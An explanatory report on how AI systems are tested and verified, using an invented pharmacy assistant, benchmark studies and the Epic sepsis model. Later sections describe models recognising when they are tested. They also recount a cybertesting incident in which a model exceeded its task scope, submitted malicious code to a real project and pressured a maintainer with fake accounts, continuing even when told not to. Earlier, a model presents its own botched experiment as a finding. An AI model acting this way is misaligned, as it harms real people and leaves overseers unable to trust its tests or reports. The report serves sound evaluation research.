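# Verifying that AI systems work as intended: why it is hard, what testing, disclosure and outside assessment can do, and who should answer for failures

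## What it means for an AI system to work as intended

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is software that produces answers, predictions or decisions using a model, which is a large mathematical function that a computer has fitted to example data. Hospitals use such systems to read scans, employers use them to sort job applications, and members of the public ask chatbots questions. Most people who rely on these products cannot check the results themselves, so they depend on tests that others ran, the seller's disclosures, outside assessors and regulators, and the prospect of compensation when something goes wrong. All of these require some standard for what the system was supposed to do, which is harder to state for AI than for most products.

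### An invented example

Suppose a small firm sells an assistant that answers questions about medicines. A pharmacy chain offers the assistant in its phone app, where customers ask about doses, side effects and which medicines they can take together. The assistant uses a large language model, a model that generates text piece by piece, which another company trained. The firm rents access to this model and adds its own written instructions, a library of approved patient leaflets and a filter that blocks certain answers.

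The company that trained the language model is the model developer. The small firm is the provider, because it turns the model into a product and sells it under its own name. The pharmacy chain, which puts the product to use, is the deployer, and the customer is the end user. People who don't use the app but live with the consequences of its output, such as a child whose father asks about a dose, are affected persons. The companies together make up the product's supply chain.

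| Party in the invented example | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's inner workings, its training data, its own test results | The model and the computers that run it |
| Provider | Its instructions, leaflets and filter; customers' questions and the answers | Those added parts, and whose model it rents |
| Deployer (pharmacy chain) | The finished app, the provider's documents, customers' complaints | Who gets the app, with what warnings, and whether a pharmacist is on call |
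| End user | The answer on the screen, and their own state of health | The wording of the question, and whether to follow the answer |

A customer with kidney disease may not think to mention it. The provider could make the assistant ask about it, but the provider cannot see how the model learned about kidneys. The model developer may not know that anyone uses its model for medicines.

### Design, claims and needs

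"As intended" can refer to a system's design, its seller's claims or its users' needs. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) considered three similar definitions and found each inadequate. Defining functionality as fitness for an intended use fails because some intended uses are impossible. Defining it as meeting the seller's claims is incomplete because a system can meet those claims without solving the buyer's problem. Defining it as meeting the expectations of everyone concerned is too broad because it includes ethical questions well beyond whether a product functions.

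The invented assistant shows how a system can meet one standard and fail another. Suppose its provider designed it to refer every question about combining medicines to a pharmacist. At eleven at night a customer asks whether she can take a painkiller with her blood thinner, and the assistant tells her to ask a pharmacist in the morning. It has done what its designers intended, but she still does not know whether to take the tablet. If the pharmacy chain advertised answers at any hour, the assistant has also failed to do what the advertisement promised.

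Real systems raise the same difficulty. *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026) describes MIND, a psychiatry model that generally could not answer questions about drug interactions. The paper presents this as appropriate because such questions depend heavily on context and mostly belong with a clinician. That is a reasonable defence of the design, but it does little for a patient who cannot reach a clinician.

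The design can also fail even when the customer gets what she needs. The invented assistant might go against its instructions, answer the blood-thinner question from the model's general training, and get it right. The provider would then have no particular reason to expect the next such answer to be right.

A claim about an AI system can be true and still mislead. *MDIA* (2026), a paper on a medical AI system, cites a 2025 evaluation in Britain's National Health Service of a language model used for medication safety. The model detected 100 percent of clinical issues but achieved complete resolution in only 46.9 percent, mostly because it applied guidelines rigidly without regard to the patient. A seller could truthfully advertise the first figure and leave out the second.

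Engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification means checking that a specific claim about a system is true, for instance that the invented assistant refers every interaction question to a pharmacist. Validation means checking that a system does what its users need in the conditions where they use it. Teaching slides from UC Irvine summarize verification as "Am I building the product right?" and validation as "Am I building the right product?" The slides take their formal definitions from a 1984 article by the software engineer Barry Boehm, which defines validation as checking whether finished software complies with its requirements. That check is enough when the requirements capture what people need, but in the invented case they left out something the customer with the blood thinner needed.

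### Why a trained model has no complete specification

An ordinary program might work out a child's dose by multiplying body weight by a fixed number of milligrams and capping the result. Someone would have written that rule down before the code existed, so a tester can use it to work out what the program should return for any weight. If the program returns anything else, it is wrong.

Nobody can write the equivalent document for a trained model. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives the example of a neural network (the type of model behind most current AI) that sorts pictures of animals. The network is presumably correct when it labels a dog as a dog, but it is extremely hard to state mathematically which pictures show dogs, and anyone who could do so would probably not need the network. The same is true of defining a sound answer to any question about medicines, however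 a customer words it.

The provider of the invented assistant has written instructions for the model, but "be cautious with older patients" does not settle the right answer to any particular question from an eighty-year-old. Development teams therefore use substitutes. According to *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), teams that build on language models increasingly express requirements as sets of reference examples, scoring rubrics and pass thresholds, which they rerun throughout the product's life. These specify what the system should do in the cases they contain. What it should do in all other cases remains a matter of judgement, and how well a finite set of cases can represent the rest is a statistical question.

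### Why the same question can get different answers

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so the same question should produce the same answer every time.

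In practice, a model often gives different responses to the same request, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, reports a test in which a model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

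The cause is that computers round as they add, so the order of a sum can change its result. For example, a computer calculates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A server processes many people's requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a small rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text then continues from a different word. The invented assistant's answer could therefore depend on how many other people were using the same model at that moment.

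Thinking Machines Lab also showed that the problem can be fixed. When it rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 texts came out identical. The fix slowed the work down. In a separate trial on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. Whoever runs the model can accept that slowdown, but the provider of the invented assistant only rents the model and may not even be able to switch off the random draw. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) notes that DeepSeek's reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers, accepts a temperature setting, but the setting has no effect.

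Answers can be worded differently and still agree, as "Queens" and "New York City" can describe the same location. *Assessing the reliability of AI-generated responses to patient-oriented lung cancer questions* sensibly counts repeated answers as consistent when a patient would come away with the same understanding. Recent models can also be fairly steady. *Performance of deepseek-R1 and ChatGPT-5.4 thinking* reports high agreement when the two models took the same medical laboratory examination three times, although a few answers changed. Even perfect consistency would not show that a system is correct, since it can give the same wrong dose every time. Still, because answers can vary, a pharmacist who tries a question once and approves of the answer has seen only one of the answers that customers may get.

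### What mathematical proof can cover

A test checks one input at a time, whereas formal verification proves that a property holds for every input in a defined region. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) defines the problem as deciding whether ψ(f(x)) holds for all x in X, where f is the network, X is the set of permitted inputs and ψ is the property. The property researchers study most is local robustness, which means that changing an input by less than some amount ε never alters the network's classification.

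The usual method tracks the range of values that each layer of the network could produce. These ranges always contain the true values but can be much too wide. Suppose two numbers, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1. Their sum and their difference both lie between −2 and 2. Adding the sum to the difference gives 2x₁, which also lies between −2 and 2, but a method that adds the two ranges without accounting for their shared inputs returns −4 to 4. Over many layers, the ranges can become too wide to prove anything. Tools then split the region into pieces and examine each separately, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially. For a common type of network, the problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

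Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the state of the art and still call neural network verification "an open problem". The largest network in their contest has 138 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and verification tools check whether altered pixels can change how it labels an image. One entry, which comes close to the invented assistant, includes a network of about 4,000 parameters that classifies questions to a medical chatbot. The tools try to prove that its classification stays the same across a region of numerical codes built from rewordings of a question. Such a network could screen questions before they reach a larger model, but the proof would not cover the larger model's answers.

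One restricted kind of proof is now possible for full-sized language models. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computed guaranteed bounds on the probability that a model's answer to a given prompt passes an automatic check, for models of 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. The program explores the possible answers as a branching tree, starting with the most probable. The lower bound is the total probability of the answers found to pass, and the upper bound is one minus the total probability of those found to fail. The gap between the bounds is the probability of the answers not yet resolved. Computing the bounds took about two minutes per prompt.

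The method still has severe restrictions. The answers were at most 32 tokens long, and each bound holds for a single prompt, though sampling many prompts allows a statistical statement about a wider set. The method needs the model's own probabilities, so a firm that rents a model through an online interface cannot use it. In a test for insecure code, the program left 143 of 300 prompts undecided for one of the smaller models. The guarantee also depends on the automatic check, which for the invented assistant would have to decide whether advice about medicines is sound. Another AI model could make that decision, but the proof would then be only as reliable as that model's judgement.

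Stating formally what a system should do may turn out to be a greater obstacle than computing power. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) says the leading AI models of late 2025 crossed a threshold in formal proof. A proof-checking program rejects any faulty step these models propose, but it cannot catch a mistake in the statement they set out to prove. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that carry out tasks on their own, lists translating requirements into formal terms among the problems still open. In the invented assistant, the conventional code, such as the part that forwards a question to a pharmacist, could well come with a proof, but the advice could not, because nobody has written down what good advice is.

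### A way of sorting failures

Raji and colleagues found no satisfactory definition of a working system, so they classified the ways systems fail instead. They started from a public repository of more than 800 incidents and controversies, kept 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology had led to reported harm, and grouped them by cause into four main categories.

Some tasks are impossible for any system because the data have no sound connection with what the system is supposed to predict. In 2020 researchers at Harrisburg University announced software that would infer criminality from a person's face, which better engineering could not have made work. Other systems fail because of poor engineering, at tasks a competent team might be able to do. In 2011 Idaho set out to use a formula to calculate how much Medicaid assistance people with developmental and intellectual disabilities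 could receive. After sudden cuts, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho asked how the formula worked and was told it was a trade secret. A lawsuit forced its disclosure. The formula's makers had discarded two-thirds of their records because of entry errors and nonsensical data, and had built the formula on the rest.

Other failures appear only after deployment, when a system meets conditions that its makers did not prepare for. When asked what to do during a seizure, a language model in Google's search engine returned advice on what not to do, because it could not handle the negation in its source. The last category covers failures of communication, including false and misleading claims. In 2018 the ACLU of Northern California ran Amazon's facial recognition product, Rekognition, at its default setting, and it falsely matched 28 members of Congress with police mugshots. Amazon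 replied that police should set the confidence threshold at 95 or 99 percent. The company's promotional material had used 80 or 85 percent, and the advice to go higher was in manuals that users did not read.

The categories overlap. Idaho's formula also appears as a system without a safety feature, because the officials who heard appeals felt they had no authority to question its results. The collection cannot be used to estimate how often AI fails, since it leaves out every system that worked, and its cases end before the current generation of language models. Evidence on today's systems can be more favorable. In *SafeMed-R1* (2026), two senior clinicians and a pharmacist rated answers from a medical language model and junior doctors to 30 written cases on medication safety. The ratings showed no significant difference in correctness, and the model scored higher on safety.

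The classification is most useful for working out who could have prevented a given failure, which also bears on legal liability. If the hypothetical assistant quotes an outdated leaflet, the provider can replace the leaflet. If it handles misspelt brand names badly, the pharmacy chain may hear the complaints first, but only the provider or the model developer can fix the fault. The software may need no repair if the chain advertises it as a substitute for a pharmacist when the provider built it to refer hard questions to one.

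## What a test result shows about behaviour in use

Suppose the provider of the invented assistant asks it 1,000 customer questions before launch, and the pharmacists who check the answers find no dangerous ones. This is encouraging, but the pharmacy chain wants to know how often the assistant will give its customers a dangerous answer. If the test resembles real use, a simple formula uses the absence of failures to set an upper limit on the failure rate. Even then, the test may not measure what the chain cares about.

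### How much a clean test proves

Let p be the chance that the assistant gives a dangerous answer to a randomly chosen customer question. One test produces no dangerous answer with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests produce none with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set the upper limit on p at the value that makes this second probability 5 percent, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the upper limit is about 3/n.

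If a system passes all of n tests, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the bound is about 3 in 1,000. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but a test of this size cannot show that.

Suppose the assistant gives a dangerous answer to 1 question in 20,000. The chance that 1,000 tests all come out clean is (1 − 1/20,000)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 95 percent, so the test will very probably miss the problem. If customers hold 200,000 conversations a week and ask one question in each, about 10 conversations a week will produce a dangerous answer. The same clean result would also be compatible with a much higher rate, such as 3 in 1,000, which would mean 600 dangerous answers a week.

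To bound the failure rate at 1 in 20,000, the provider needs about 60,000 tests without a failure. A pharmacist who spent two minutes on each answer would take 2,000 hours to check them. An assistant whose true rate is exactly 1 in 20,000 would have only a 5 percent chance of passing all 60,000, and one that is ten times safer would still fail at least once about a quarter of the time. The provider can continue after one failure, but it would then need about 95,000 tests in total for the same bound.

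### What breaks the calculation

The rule of three assumes that each test is an independent draw from the questions customers will ask, and that the grader always recognizes a dangerous answer. Testers rarely meet these conditions in full.

A test can miss a failure if its questions differ from the ones customers ask. Suppose 1 percent of customers leave out an illness that matters, such as kidney disease, and the assistant answers 1 in 200 of them dangerously. That alone would give 1 in 20,000 customers a dangerous answer. If the provider writes its test questions from the approved leaflets and always states the relevant illnesses, it could run a million tests without seeing this failure. Questions collected during a trial in a few shops would be much better, although customers may ask different things once they trust the app. The model may also behave differently when it detects that it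 is being tested, or change after the test.

Failures can also be related. If the provider writes 6,000 questions and rewords each in ten ways, it has 60,000 tests, but an assistant that is wrong about a particular medicine will probably be wrong in all ten versions. In the extreme case, ten versions provide no more information than one, and the upper bound is 3 in 6,000, or 1 in 2,000, which is ten times as high as the provider thinks.

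Grading 60,000 answers by hand is expensive, so the provider might use another language model instead. If that model catches only half of the dangerous answers and flags none of the 60,000, the upper bound on the rate of dangerous answers is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 20,000. The model may also wrongly flag safe answers. If it does so for 1 in 1,000, the pharmacists will have to sort through about 60 false alarms to find the one or two dangerous answers it caught. Models may also be biased graders. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and found that they preferred their own output to better human work.

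AI agents are harder to test because they carry out tasks in several steps. Suppose a later version of the invented assistant can look up prescriptions, check for interactions, order refills and message a pharmacist. With ten possible actions at each of six steps, there are a million possible sequences, and 60,000 tests could cover at most 6 percent of them. Small error rates also add up over many steps. An agent that makes a serious mistake in 1 of every 20,000 steps will make one in about 1 of every 1,000 twenty-step tasks.

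Current agents can succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time. Mercor (2026), a company that supplies training data to AI developers, ran models four times on each of a set of professional tasks. The most consistent model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all four runs on 56.3 percent of the tasks. On some tasks, a model found the information it needed in one run and did not look for it in another. Toloka, a data-labelling company, reports in *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* that Anthropic's Fable 5 solved 57.8 percent of the business tasks in its test in all five runs. Both companies designed their own tests and have a commercial interest in them, but the figures suggest that one successful demonstration of an agent is weak evidence that it will succeed again.

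### Estimating failures too rare to see

Model developers face much larger numbers than a pharmacy chain does. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, note that OpenAI's ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a failure that occurs once in a million messages would happen about 2,500 times a day. Researchers have been looking for ways to estimate such rates without running millions of tests.

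Testers can learn more from each question by estimating how often it would get a dangerous answer. A question that gets a safe answer once may still get a dangerous one on the five-hundredth attempt, because the model picks its words partly at random. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a question produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. They measured this probability for a small set of questions, then used the highest values to forecast the highest value in a much larger set.

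The forecast extends a trend among the questions most likely to produce a dangerous answer. Suppose the worst 1 in 100 of the assistant's test questions produce one at least once in 10,000 attempts (10⁻⁴), and the worst 1 in 1,000 do so at least once in 1,000 attempts (10⁻³). Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. The method assumes that it will keep shrinking by about a quarter each time the number of questions grows tenfold, to 2.25 for 10,000 questions and about 1.69 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 questions would then produce a dangerous answer about once in 49 attempts. This example uses only two points, but Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest values in the sample.

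The researchers tested the method on requests for help with making dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts from 900 questions to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86 percent of cases. Across all test sizes, the forecasts for the worst question were too low 34 percent of the time. These underestimates are the errors to worry about because they give developers a false sense of security.

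The method needs test questions from the same population as the real ones, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the two differ. Ten extreme values from a small sample can also mislead. The number of queries may be a problem for a provider that rents a model and sees only its text, because it has to estimate each probability by asking the same question repeatedly. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues drew 100 answers, and sometimes 500, to each of 10,000 questions. They could grade these by searching for a keyword such as "bleach", which would not work for advice about medicines.

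Liu and colleagues instead concentrate on answers that are starting to go wrong. Their program has the model write many answers to the same prompt and pauses it at intervals. At each pause, it groups the partial answers by how likely they seem to end badly and gives each group about the same number of continuations. Weights correct for the extra continuations that risky answers receive. Suppose there are 100 partial answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and two look risky. The program might replace those two with 50 copies that share their combined weight of 0.02, so each copy has a weight of 0.0004. If five copies end in a dangerous answer and nothing else does, the estimated probability is 5 × 0.0004, or 1 in 500.

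Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the program sorts the partial answers, though poor sorting makes any single estimate less precise. The method could greatly reduce the number of answers needed, since plain sampling may need about a million to measure a probability of 1 in 100,000 reliably. But it handles one prompt at a time, so it cannot measure how often customers ask the questions that lead to failures. It also requires a scoring model that can recognize the failure. The sorting uses the language model's internal workings, which the provider of the invented assistant cannot see.

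In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) estimate the probability of even rarer events by multiplying a series of larger probabilities. If 1 input in 10 brings a model part of the way to a failure, 1 in 10 of those brings it further, and so on through six stages, the overall probability is 1 in a million. They apply this method to events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They work with the numbers inside the model because a search through possible texts often finds no trigger and returns an estimate of zero.

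Parulekar and Liu's method was often more accurate than the best existing one, which tends to overestimate. They point out that someone auditing for catastrophic failures may still prefer the overestimate, while someone who has to investigate every alarm may not. The experiments are still a long way from medical advice, since the models had only one to four layers and the "failure" was the choice of one particular token. The estimates also depend on how well a fitted statistical model describes the values inside the network.

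### Whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests

A test can be large, representative and accurately graded and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test's scores support claims about the ability it is meant to measure. The term comes from psychological testing, where nobody can observe traits such as personality directly.

The problem is common in benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks developers use to compare models. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area. About 78 percent defined what they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.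 Only 16 percent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers often could not tell whether one model's lead over another was due to chance. Just over half of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid.

Bean and colleagues explain how benchmark questions that seem reasonable can mislead. If a benchmark borrows problems from a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators, the numbers will have been chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on those problems would not predict how it does with larger numbers, which language models find harder. Models may also have seen the questions during training. On GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, models scored significantly lower on similar questions newly written by researchers, which suggests that some of the original scores came from memory.

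The provider of the invented assistant could run into both problems if it advertised a high score on medical licensing questions. An exam question typically states the patient's age, illnesses and medicines, then asks for the best of several options. A customer may mention none of these and may not know which matter. The score would be some evidence of the model's medical knowledge, but little evidence of whether the assistant asks about kidney disease before it recommends a painkiller. Better evidence would be that assistants with higher scores make fewer mistakes with real customers.

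The review left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and for most papers a single expert made the main assessment. When two experts assessed the same 46 papers, they agreed only moderately. But the problems seem to have continued after the period the review covers. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October, verified one and found three flawed. It could not reach a verdict on the other four because too little information about them had been published.

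### Benchmark rank and real work

Epoch AI has also compared benchmark scores with performance on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) give models tasks that Epoch's employees do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grade the results by hand against the standards they would apply to a colleague. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

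In the November 2026 round, Hong found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. The two are roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, so anyone choosing between them by index score would have missed a substantial difference in how well they did this work.

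When a system scores 65 percent, a person may have to do more than the remaining third of the work. In the October round, Hong and colleagues watched GPT-6 Astra run a pilot experiment on other models. Astra set their text allowance so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Anyone relying on the report would have had to spot the mistake, work out its cause and run the experiment again.

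Benchmark results can differ from performance in use partly because benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to grade. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, looked at three benchmarks of paid digital work and found that the tasks were well defined and fairly self-contained, whereas employees often have to find out what the task is. Averaging scores also hides differences between skills. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra is two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's overall index but three points behind it in software engineering.

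Epoch's hand grading doesn't settle which model is better, because the October round had eleven tasks, all from one organisation, and other tests of professional work rank the models differently. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, put GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance. The scores vary even more than the rankings. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human judges rated Fable 5's work at least as good as a paid professional's on 15.8 percent of freelance projects. A pharmacy chain could learn little from any of these figures about how a model handles medication questions, so it would need a test built from its own customers' conversations.

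### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals had this problem years earlier with a much simpler kind of model. Sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs, is a leading cause of death in hospital. Early treatment saves lives, so warning staff before they would otherwise notice it could be very valuable. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that scores a patient's risk of sepsis from their record and alerts staff when the score is high. Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Hundreds of US hospitals used it.

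The first large outside check came in June 2021 with *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, by Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan. They compared the model's scores with patients' outcomes for 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team measured 0.63.

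According to NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospital stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67 percent. It still sent alerts for 18 percent of all stays, or roughly 6,900, of which 843 involved sepsis, about one in eight. Many of those alerts gave staff no new information, since the cases that the model caught and clinicians had missed made up only 7 percent of all sepsis cases.

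Much of the gap between the two accuracy figures seems to come from how each side defined sepsis. The Michigan team used clinical criteria from US health agencies, while Epic had relied on billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients or hospitals. Epic's figure could therefore be accurate under its own definition without showing how well the tool predicts the cases that hospitals care about.

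The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so a model can look accurate by detecting the doctor's suspicion. This may help explain a later result from two county emergency departments in Texas. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, found that the model caught 14.7 percent of sepsis cases there, with a median warning time of zero minutes. Results varied from place to place. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside studies of the original model reported AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

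Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Epic trained it on an international clinical definition of sepsis and had it learn from each hospital's own data, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. It outperformed the original on every measure at every site. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 for this version, and this time the outside results were similar or better.

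| Health system | AUC | Alert score needed to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases | Flagged encounters that involved sepsis | Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

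Even at MetroHealth, the best site, most alerts were false because sepsis is rare. Of every 1,000 encounters there, about 18 involved sepsis, and the model caught 11 of those. It also wrongly flagged about 4 percent of the other 982, or 39 encounters. Hospitals also use different alert scores, which is another reason for each to run its own check. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting of 37 instead of using 14, it would have missed far more of its patients with sepsis.

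Epic advises against relying on its sepsis model in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who had sepsis by then but no count. At Michigan, that removed 30 percent of sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would lower the share of cases caught from 60 percent to about 42. The study also did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. Because staff were already acting on the alerts, they may have prompted some of the tests and antibiotic orders that the researchers used to identify sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate than it is.

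By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first.

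## When the system tested is not the system people use

Hospitals that still use the first version of Epic's sepsis model can learn little about their own alerts from the favorable results for the second version. Unlike these hospitals, customers of a language model often cannot find out which version they are using.

The results of even a large, realistic and accurately graded test of the invented assistant may not apply to the app that customers use. The model may have behaved differently because it recognized the test, or the provider may have submitted a special version. The developer may have updated the model since the test, or the company that hosts it may be running a cheaper one.

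### Models that recognize tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or inferred, that someone is testing it. A model that recognizes a test may be more careful than it would be with a customer, which makes the result too favorable. It may instead be less careful if it treats the people in the test as imaginary. Many tests are easy to recognize because their questions are neater and more complete than the ones customers type.

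Researchers can measure evaluation awareness by asking models to tell tests from real use. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) assembled 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked 12 models up to five questions about each record, such as whether its main purpose was to get something done or to measure the model. Each record's score was the share of a model's answers that pointed to a test. The AUC, the measure used for the sepsis model, is here the chance that a random test record scores higher than a random record of real use. Across the models, the AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each commercial family the newest model did best.

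These figures show what models can recognize when asked, which is probably more than they notice unprompted. The method also assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. The choice of records also affects the scores. All the models tended to judge records written by Claude, Anthropic's family of models, to be from real use, and the writer's identity explained about 11 percent of the variation in scores.

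Testers can also read the reasoning that many models write out before answering, which sometimes mentions a test. Testers with access to a model's inner workings can look there too for signs that it has recognized a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared the two approaches in six models whose parameters are public. They gave each model 16 pairs of prompts, one mentioning a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and averaged the differences between the numbers that the paired prompts produced inside the model. They then checked whether new prompts produced numbers closer to the "user" or the "evaluator" end of that average difference.

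At the best layer of each model, this internal measure separated test prompts from real ones with an AUC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's responses to test prompts gave no written sign that the model recognized the test, and the internal measure barely predicted which responses would. A model may therefore have recognized a test even if its reasoning never mentions one. The internal measure is rough, though, since it did worse than guessing at several layers.

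Anthropic has used internal evidence on its own models. In about 29 percent of transcripts from the main behavioural tests of Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs that the model privately considered it might be in a test, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the company's report about the model. An outside tester who sees only text could not have obtained that figure.

Researchers disagree about how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link spontaneous mentions of a test to more refusals and inflated safety scores. It also cites experiments in which altering a model's internal representation of being in a test changed its willingness to comply with harmful requests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language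 Models* (2026), however, cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned a test. The findings may be compatible, because altering a model's internals shows that recognising a test can affect behaviour, but not how often it does so in an ordinary test.

The possibility has already stopped some assessments. In January 2026 Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for misaligned behaviour, received early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's report on the model, quoted in a forum post by Ivanov, Apollo found no egregious misalignment but saw the model mention testing very often. Apollo therefore did not believe it could learn much about whether the model was aligned without substantial further experiments.

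### The UK AI Security Institute's replays

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that models in its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and organisations. The models' task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the test conditions were deliberately permissive, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's model Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. According to AISI (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

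Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as though they were part of the exercise. This suggested that the model behaved badly because it thought it was harming nobody, and that it might behave well once it knew the people were real.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation by replaying the incident. During long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took such a summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue, while a simulator with no internet access supplied the results of its actions. Separately, they asked the model about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

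With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added an explicit instruction not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. A mistaken belief that the maintainer was simulated therefore cannot fully explain the attacks. The researchers suspect that the model's reasoning favoured whatever conclusion let it finish the task, but they had little information about its training and could not establish the cause.

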